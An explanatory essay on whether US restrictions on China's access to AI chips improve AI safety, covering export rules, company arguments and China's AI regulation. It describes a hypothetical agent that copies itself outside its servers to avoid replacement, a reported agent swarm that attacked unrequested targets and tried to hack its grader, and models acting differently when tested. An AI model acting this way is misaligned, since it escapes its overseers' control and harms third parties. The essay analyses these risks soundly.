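# Do restrictions on a rival's access to AI chips make AI safer?

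## What are the chip restrictions, and what would count as a better safety outcome?

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It does this mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Officials have justified the controls chiefly on military and economic grounds. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI itself support them because they think a rival that takes fewer precautions should not have the computing power to build the most dangerous systems. Critics answer that withholding chips does not by itself make a rival more careful, and may make it less careful or less willing to negotiate. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, though the reasoning would apply to any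 pair of rivals.

### What the chips do, and why a government can restrict them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and a program works out how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, because the computer works through the parameters again for each word of an answer. Most of these multiplications and additions don't depend on one another's results, so a chip that performs many thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

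Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors built for AI work. The US company Nvidia designs most of them and has a direct commercial stake in the rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained to investors in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to US firms, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

The computing power that these chips supply is called "compute". A shortage of compute limits how large a model a developer can train, and later how many people can use the model, or how many automated copies of it can work, at the same time. The same chip can usually be used for both training and running models, so a government that lets a buyer have chips for running models also lets that buyer train models, unless someone monitors how the chips are used.

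Chips are easier to restrict than software because they are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's H200 (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Chip factories depend on a few toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron of Japan and the Dutch firm ASML, whose scanners print tiny circuit patterns onto silicon. US law reaches these foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). US control over the supply is strong but incomplete, since smugglers move some chips and Chinese firms such as Huawei make their own.

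### The US rules from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first controls, which took effect on October 7 of that year. The Bureau, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, began requiring a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China, and said it would presume against granting most applications. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the help Americans could give Chinese plants producing them. Nvidia then designed two chips, the A800 and the H800, to fit within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau added a limit on "performance density", roughly a chip's computing speed relative to its size. Officials said this limit would cover both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily.

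In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion framework, a worldwide system of export controls. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eighteen close allies could buy chips without restriction. Most other countries could each buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips, with extra allowances for small orders and for companies that met security standards. The presumption of denial stayed in place for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The framework also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or change them.

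The government never enforced the framework, which industry and several US partners had protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to apply it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The government did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

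President Donald Trump loosened the limits on China itself in December 2025, when he said after a meeting with Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that

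- sales to China would not delay American orders;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to US customers;
- the buyer would screen the people who used the chips remotely;
- an independent US laboratory would check the chips' performance before export.

The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a congressional committee's figures in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Many of the approved chips did not reach their buyers. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By late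 2026, both governments were restricting the flow of chips, for different reasons.

Nvidia itself then stopped shipping. On November 17, 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that Kress did not say why. Huang had left the post days earlier in a scandal over a relationship with the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang has since returned as chief executive and defended sales to China before Congress again in early December. The January licensing policy still stands, so Nvidia could resume shipments without a change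 in US law.

Another way to use the chips was to rent them. Remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

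*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites an estimate that the threshold of twelve million units equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Working at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 of these chips would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training run size singled out in the diffusion framework. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need nearly 13,000 chips, and in practice more, because no cluster runs at its peak speed for long. The threshold therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business use while catching anyone who tries to rent enough chips in one place for a run of that size.

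The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-owned buyers. Its legal basis is open to dispute because, as WilmerHale points out, the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations and had lobbied for a new statute on the matter.

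Congress may soon go further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that all three main bills were already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include them in the final text, Bloomberg journalist Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed that text as of December 4, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

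The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has now announced that it will require some overseas customers to install Nvidia's own tracking software. The MATCH Act's sponsors want allied countries to stop selling chipmaking tools to China. As introduced, the bill gave those countries 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States imposed its own on their companies. The latest version would also require toolmakers to seek US permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft would have banned. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over chip exports and, for at least 18 months, block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's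 Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. It too has provisions against remote access.

### Official aims and the safety aim

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop China from using advanced computing for military modernisation, including the design and testing of nuclear weapons and missiles, and for mass surveillance. It again cited military modernisation in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). With the H200 decision, the emphasis moved towards economics and relative strength. The Bureau cited the need to maintain US "technological superiority", and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales as good for the American technology industry.

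The official text that comes closest to a safety argument is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It warns that more capable models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons and mount cyberattacks, and it offers chips to foreign buyers who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". China could not take up the offer, and the conditions the Bureau described were meant to protect stored models from theft and chips from diversion. The announcement did not address AI systems that escape their developers' control.

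The H200 rule shows how the aims of military advantage and safety differ. The independent laboratory tests the chip, but not the models later trained on it. A Chinese developer could meet every condition listed in the rule's preamble and still release a model without checking whether it helps people make weapons. If the aim is military advantage, a longer American lead (how far the country's best models are ahead of another's, usually given in months) is a gain in itself, but for safety it is a gain only if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

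AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when a state, group or individual deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. For instance, a small terrorist group might ask a model to solve production problems in making a nerve agent. Loss of control is when an AI system causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop it. For example, a company might put an AI agent in charge of its servers, and the agent might copy itself to outside machines when staff try to replace it, leaving them unable to find all the copies.

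Safety controls are measures that a developer or a state takes to prevent either kind of harm, such as testing a model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, securing it against theft and limiting its release. For example, a developer might ask chemists to try to extract nerve-agent instructions from a new model, and release it only once they fail. Export controls determine who gets the chips, but not what the owner does with them. Different safety controls also stop different actors. Refusal training may stop the terrorist group, but it does little against a government that can order the developer to supply a version without the refusals, and it may do nothing to stop the agent on the servers.

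### Four ways to judge the policy

The outcome that chip restrictions affect most directly is the capability of the rival's AI systems. This includes both the quality of the rival's best model and the number of copies the rival can run, since a thousand automated hackers can do more damage than ten. Lower capability limits the harm that a hostile state can do on purpose or a runaway system can do by accident. However, chip restrictions cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

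A second outcome is how carefully the rival develops AI, including whether its companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, whether they hold back the ones that fail, and whether the state requires them to do so. Precautions have to improve as models become more capable, because those that suffice for a chatbot may be far too weak for an agent with access to a company's servers.

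How carefully the restricting country develops its own AI matters just as much as how carefully its rival does, although debates over export controls often leave this out. A system that escapes control is as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou. A comfortable lead might give American companies time for more testing, but they might use that time to build faster instead. Any assessment of the restrictions therefore has to include their effects at home as well as abroad.

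Finally, restrictions could affect the chance of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Neither government can make the other's laboratories safe on its own, so some dangers may call for joint rules, such as a promise, backed by inspections, that neither side will release a model that fails an agreed weapons test. Restrictions might give Washington something to trade for such a promise, or they might convince Beijing that the talks are a trick to keep it behind.

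A policy can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Suppose restrictions halve the number of Chinese systems capable of causing a disaster, but developers short of chips cut back on testing, which makes each remaining system twice as likely to cause one. The expected number of disasters from Chinese systems then stays the same. If developers keep testing as much as before, that number falls by half. But if American companies grow more careless because they feel secure in their lead, the total expected number could rise even though China's share has shrunk.

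How much weight each outcome deserves depends on which danger worries someone most. Someone who mainly fears that the Chinese state will use AI against its enemies has reason to put capability first, because a state can override its companies' safety controls. To someone who mainly fears loss of control, a careless lab in either country is a threat, so a policy that slows one country but speeds up the other may gain nothing.

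## Why would someone worried about AI safety keep advanced chips from a rival?

Supporters of chip restrictions rarely spell out the whole safety argument. It needs at least five premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause great harm.
2. The rival would take fewer precautions than the restricting country, or would do harm with AI on purpose.
3. Without enough advanced chips, the rival cannot build the most dangerous systems, or cannot build them as soon.
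4. The shortage does not make the rival so much less careful that the danger grows even though its systems are weaker.
5. The restricting country uses the time it gains to make AI safer.

Someone could accept the first three and still oppose the policy.

### How chips limit what a rival can build

Much of the argument in its current form comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain if they fall behind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) worried about a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could use a computer as a person would and work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might be only a year or two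 away, but that it could also take considerably longer and that some of the risks might never materialise.

A country with a tenth as many chips as another could run only about a tenth as many copies of an AI model, even if it had stolen the trained model and so needed no chips to train it.

Chips also limit how good a model can be. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a small cut in a rival's compute would barely lower its score. On these numbers, a developer that can solve 60% of the tasks would have to lose about three quarters of its compute before its score fell to 48%.

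Amodei wrote the essay after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the performance of leading American models at a lower reported training cost. He argued that chips still matter despite such gains in efficiency, because when a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of performance, developers spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought a trade of that size could be hidden, but that one of $10 billion or $100 billion would be hard to hide. On this view, the restrictions could let tens of thousands of chips through and still keep a rival from getting millions.

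Talent, electricity and good ideas matter too, but a government has no easy way to keep them from a rival. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made this point to the Senate in December 2025, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Some Chinese executives also see chip access as a constraint. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on chip shipments were.

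A rival can get around a chip shortage, however. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, acknowledges that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic treats these as loopholes for the government to close, and adds that a developer still needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. But if copying can replace even part of the work of training, a given cut in chips will reduce the rival's capability by less than Amodei's round numbers imply.

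### Who would do the harm

People who fear a rival's AI may have different disasters in mind, and the rival's safety controls matter for only some of those disasters.

One fear, the subject of Amodei's DeepSeek essay, is that the Chinese state will use AI against its own citizens or against other countries. If China obtained millions of chips, he wrote, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not obtain them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He said he wanted to prevent China from "gaining military dominance", but not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. These aims are hard to reconcile, because the chips that could run a drug-discovery model could also run a military one.

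Amodei objected to the government that DeepSeek's staff answer to. He called the staff themselves "smart, curious researchers" and did not accuse them of carelessness. He had made a similar case weeks earlier with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). A year later in Davos he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. The comparison fits a worry that a government might choose to use AI as a weapon, and has little to do with how carefully anyone tests a chatbot.

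In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra described how a commercial model might reach the Chinese military. Large Chinese technology companies already provide cloud computing and cybersecurity to the country's national security agencies, he said, and it would be odd if they didn't provide AI too. According to Anthropic's paper, the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Barik reports in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that the US Commerce Department justified its November 2026 rule on rented chips partly by citing the use of AI to develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage.

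Safety controls at Chinese companies would do almost nothing to reduce this danger, because the government can override them. Some controls might even increase it, since a system that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army than one that sometimes doesn't. Safety test results for Chinese models, good or bad, therefore give someone who mainly fears the Chinese state no reason to become more or less worried.

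Another fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse Chinese models, even if the Chinese state intends no harm. Anthropic also makes this argument. Its paper says that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that Chinese companies often publicly release the weights of capable models. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

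Here the developer's precautions matter a great deal, especially its decision whether to publish the weights. A chip shortage only limits how capable a model the company can train. Once the weights are public, attackers anywhere in the world can run the model on their own computers, regardless of how many chips China has. The danger would also shrink, with or without restrictions, if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and Anthropic observed in the same paper that they seemed to be moving in that direction.

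The rival might also lose control of a system that nobody meant to use for harm. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned about loss of control, citing a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

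Safety controls are central to this danger, because how a developer trains, tests and monitors a system affects whether it escapes and how soon anyone notices. The Chinese government has its own reasons to prevent such an accident, which would threaten China as much as anyone, but it has no such reason to give up military AI.

The claim that China lacks safety controls is relevant to misuse by outsiders and to loss of control, but hardly at all to misuse by the state. Public arguments tend not to separate these dangers. Anthropic's paper recommends tighter chip controls in response to both China's military use of AI and the weak safeguards on Chinese models, though a reader could easily accept one concern and doubt the other.

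### What the extra time is for

Even if the restrictions hold a rival back, the leading country still has to use its lead to make AI safer. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei accepted the common objection that if the United States slows down by itself, China will overtake it. He suggested using export controls to build a lead first. If they put the United States two years ahead, American developers might spend six months of that time protecting against the dangers of their own systems. He called this his best guess and said it might be futile.

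Pausing shortens the lead, so a country that starts two years ahead and pauses for six months is left with a year and a half. But in May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", so a six-month pause might have used up most or all of it. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on tighter chip controls and less distillation.

It is also not clear that Anthropic's May paper proposes using the lead to be more cautious. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is still growing, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. The paper's safety argument is mostly that when two countries are close, companies feel pushed to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate. A larger lead should relieve that pressure. That is plausible, but it is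 a prediction about how companies will behave, and a lead that keeps growing suggests that they are not slowing down much. Amodei's earlier essay on DeepSeek went further, raising the possibility that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI can help build better AI.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thought this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

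Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

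In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In this plan, the restrictions are meant to let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. But Amodei also wrote that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) noted, and Beijing objected to the essay within days.

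OpenAI, which also competes with Chinese developers, made a similar argument two months later. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, published on November 5, 2026, introduced a policy blueprint for "compute campuses", or large data-centre sites. In it, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, the company argues that an American lead in chips makes it easier for US developers to pace advanced AI responsibly, and gives Washington and friendly governments time to improve oversight, raise safety standards and coordinate with other countries. The blueprint also calls for more data centres in the United States. More computing power at home could speed up American AI, so the argument works only if developers choose to use their lead to pace development.

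OpenAI has been less consistent on this than Anthropic. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) traces the changes. In March 2025 the company told the Trump administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026 its proposal for a federal AI framework had a single line on export controls, which did not name China, and in October congressional aides said that the company had gone quiet. In November it reportedly told lawmakers in private that it supported tighter controls. OpenAI would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but it depends on chips from Nvidia, which opposes the restrictions. Nvidia also completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI will lease.

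Anthropic publicly backs the three bills now before Congress, and it left a major trade group in September over the group's efforts to soften such measures. Its consistency is not much evidence that the argument is right, because the policy serves its commercial interest as well as its stated concern for safety.

Some people outside the AI companies hold a similar view. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for a think tank called the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues wanted to extend the American lead to gain leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks. They were less sure than Amodei about pacing, and said it might do more harm than good.

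### When a shortage of chips could backfire

If a shortage of chips leads a rival to cut back on testing, a simple formula can show how large the cutback must be to outweigh the benefit of its weaker systems. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely:

hazard = capability × (1 − share of the hazard that safety controls remove)

In a simple example, a rival has a capability of 1 and safety controls that remove half of the hazard, leaving a hazard of 0.5. If restrictions cut its capability to 0.8 and its controls still remove half, the hazard falls to 0.4. If the controls remove only 37.5% after the restrictions, the hazard returns to 0.5 (0.8 × 0.625). If they remove any less, the restrictions have made the rival more dangerous.

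The room for error depends on how careful the rival was to begin with:

| Share removed before the restrictions | Hazard before | Hazard after, if the share stays the same | Share below which the restrictions backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | None: the hazard cannot exceed 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.875 |

A very careless rival has few precautions to give up. Even if it abandoned them all, the hazard would be lower than before because its systems would be weaker. But if the rival is careful, a drop in caution from 0.9 to 0.875 is enough to cancel the benefit. So the worse someone thinks Chinese safety practice is, the less they need to worry that a chip shortage will make it worse. Evidence that Chinese developers are already careful would weaken the case for restrictions, because there would be less hazard to reduce and more caution to lose.

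The same reasoning applies to deliberate misuse by the state. Company safety controls remove almost none of that hazard to begin with, so little protection can be lost, and the hazard falls roughly in line with the rival's capability.

The less a restriction reduces a rival's capability, the smaller the decline in safety needed to cancel its benefit. On Amodei's round numbers, if a rival lost half of its compute, its score would fall from 60% to about 54%, a tenth lower. If its safety controls had been removing 50% of the hazard, the benefit would disappear if they now removed only about 44%. Weak restrictions could therefore be worse than none if they barely reduce the rival's capability but still push its developers to cut corners on safety.

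### Dangers that appear at a threshold

The formula assumes that danger grows in proportion to capability, but often it doesn't. A model that can help a terrorist with nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may be of little use if the terrorist can't manage the tenth. When a later model can help with all ten, the danger appears more or less at once. Restrictions that kept a rival at 0.8 of the dangerous level would completely prevent this kind of harm while they lasted. But if the rival keeps improving, they only delay the day it crosses the threshold.

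In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute and all the same methods would reach the leader's current level in about a year, even if it never got another chip. If the rival also doubled its compute every year, its effective compute would grow eightfold annually, and the delay would shrink to about eight months. A rival that had to discover the methods for itself, with fewer chips for experiments, would take longer. One that could distil the leader's models might need less time.

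Such a delay helps only if defences improve in the meantime. Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. In April 2026 the company gave it to selected partners so that they could fix their software first. By Anthropic's account, Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in the whole of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed when a Chinese company builds a similar model. The paper argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Even a few months' delay can therefore be valuable for software that its makers update quickly, but it is worth less to a hospital or power station that runs old software and seldom installs updates.

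Defences against other dangers may take longer to prepare. A lead of a few months might not be enough time, for example, to develop vaccines or stockpile protective equipment against a biological attack.

To guard against loss of control, developers mainly need to learn how to build systems that stay under control. American researchers might make great progress on this during the delay, but their work would make Chinese systems safer only if Chinese developers learned of the results and applied them. If American companies kept their methods secret, a Chinese system could cross the threshold a year later with the same faults it would have had without the delay.

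A hostile state poses a different problem, because what it can do depends partly on its opponents' strength. A country with better AI can detect more attacks and repair the damage faster. This lead protects the country directly, but the protection fades as the rival catches up, unless the country has used the time to build lasting defences.

### The danger from the leading country's own AI

These calculations leave out the leading country's own systems, which are more capable and could therefore do more damage. In the formula, a leading country with a capability of 1.25 needs safety controls that remove 60% of the hazard to be no more dangerous than a rival with a capability of 1 and controls that remove 50%. If the leader's controls then weakened to remove only 50%, its hazard would rise by 0.125, which is more than the 0.1 that the restrictions took off the rival's hazard in the first example.

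Early critics noticed this weakness. The technology news site 404 Media responded to the DeepSeek essay with *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, which summed up Amodei's position as preferring to live under all-powerful American-owned AI rather than all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. The jibe is partly fair. The essay compares a world in which both countries have powerful AI with one in which only the United States and its allies do, but it hardly considers whether the American systems would be safe. It assumes that they would do what their owners want and that the owners would want good things.

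Amodei has since addressed the first of these assumptions. In the ChinaTalk interview he said that Americans must also protect themselves from the systems they build, and his September essay is largely about that danger. But the essay's main example of out-of-control AI agents involved OpenAI, an American company, and he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. This is awkward for an argument that assumes the United States will be more careful than its rival.

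A supporter of restrictions can reply that none of this matters if the main fear is the Chinese state. The argument then depends only on the political judgement that elected governments are less likely than the Chinese Communist Party to abuse powerful AI. This reply is less convincing if the main fear is losing control of AI. For restrictions to reduce that risk, American developers would have to be so much more careful than Chinese ones that it made up for building stronger systems, and building them first. As long as American developers lead, they will probably build the first system capable of escaping control in a serious way, and denying chips to China does nothing to prevent that.

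## What safety controls does the Chinese state impose on AI?

A Chinese company needs government approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. Most of China's binding rules, however, concern what a chatbot may tell its users. The government has mainly issued non-binding advice on the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though in October 2026 it proposed binding limits on exporting some dangerous models and tools.

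Some supporters of chip restrictions accept that China has its own reasons to be careful. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter article defending the restrictions, calls it "ridiculous" to think that China would adopt no safety measures without Western help.

### How a chatbot gets clearance

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any general chatbot. Officials in the provider's province examine the application and test the model before the regulator's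 national office decides.

A February 2024 standard from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, sets tests that a model has to pass. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's history and political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. A model that refuses all political questions would therefore fail. Officials use the standard in their reviews, so a company can't safely ignore it even though it isn't a law.

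The provider's duties continue after launch. If the model produces illegal content, the provider has to stop the output, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and tell the authorities. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

Since September 2025, a separate regulation has required labels on AI-generated content. A synthetic video must carry a visible notice, and its file must contain hidden information identifying the company that produced it. Social media platforms must check for the hidden information and warn users when a post appears to be synthetic. These rules help against fraud and fake news, but they would not stop someone from using a model to design a weapon.

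Beijing has also regulated AI "companions", chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the final rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14.

A company that breaks the Interim Measures may receive a warning, a public reprimand or an order to correct the problem, and officials can suspend its service. Other laws allow fines. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, sets a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches. A large company could easily pay that, so suspension is the bigger threat. The amendment also added the law's first clause on AI, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* it created no new legal requirements. China still has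 no general AI law, although several groups of legal scholars have written drafts.

### Censorship and catastrophe

The 2024 standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for. The first group consists of content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or break up the country, along with the promotion of terrorism and violence. The others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

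Some of these controls overlap with AI safety concerns. A model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse to help a terrorist. But a model could give approved answers about Chinese history and still explain how to fix a faulty step in making a nerve agent, if nobody asked it about that step during the review. A high pass rate is evidence that the company can control what its model says on the topics tested, but not much evidence that it can do so on others.

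MacCarthy (2026) pointed out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China already reviews models before release. It has a regulator that can block a product, and companies that are used to submitting their models for tests. Those are advantages over a country that would have to set up such a system from nothing. MacCarthy thought Beijing could easily adapt this system to cover more dangerous abilities.

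The tests would have to change a great deal, though. Asking a chatbot questions can't show whether an AI agent with access to a company's servers would copy itself elsewhere. To find out, testers would have to give the agent tools, let it work for hours and look for signs that it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could let its strongest model write code and run experiments on its own servers for months without applying for clearance, even though a loss of control could begin during that work. Military systems fall outside the rules for the same reason. The Measures do not mention publishing model weights either, so a developer can pass the review and then release a model whose safeguards users can remove.

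### Official advice on weapons and loss of control

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng described Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Catastrophic risks are mentioned mostly in the voluntary layers. Official documents can be hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI *anquan*" policy may be about runaway AI, computer hacking or forbidden political speech.

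The most important of these documents is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, working with the national centre for cyber emergencies under the direction of the internet regulator. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that version 2.0 covers catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version and gives much more attention to open-weight models, which Chinese developers had been releasing in growing numbers. Version 2.0 discusses the misuse of these models and the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

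Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and how intelligent it is. Because the framework isn't binding, it doesn't legally require a developer to hold back a model in the top grade. But TC260 is writing national standards for applying the grades. If the internet regulator began using those standards in its reviews, they could become compulsory in practice, as the 2024 chatbot standard did.

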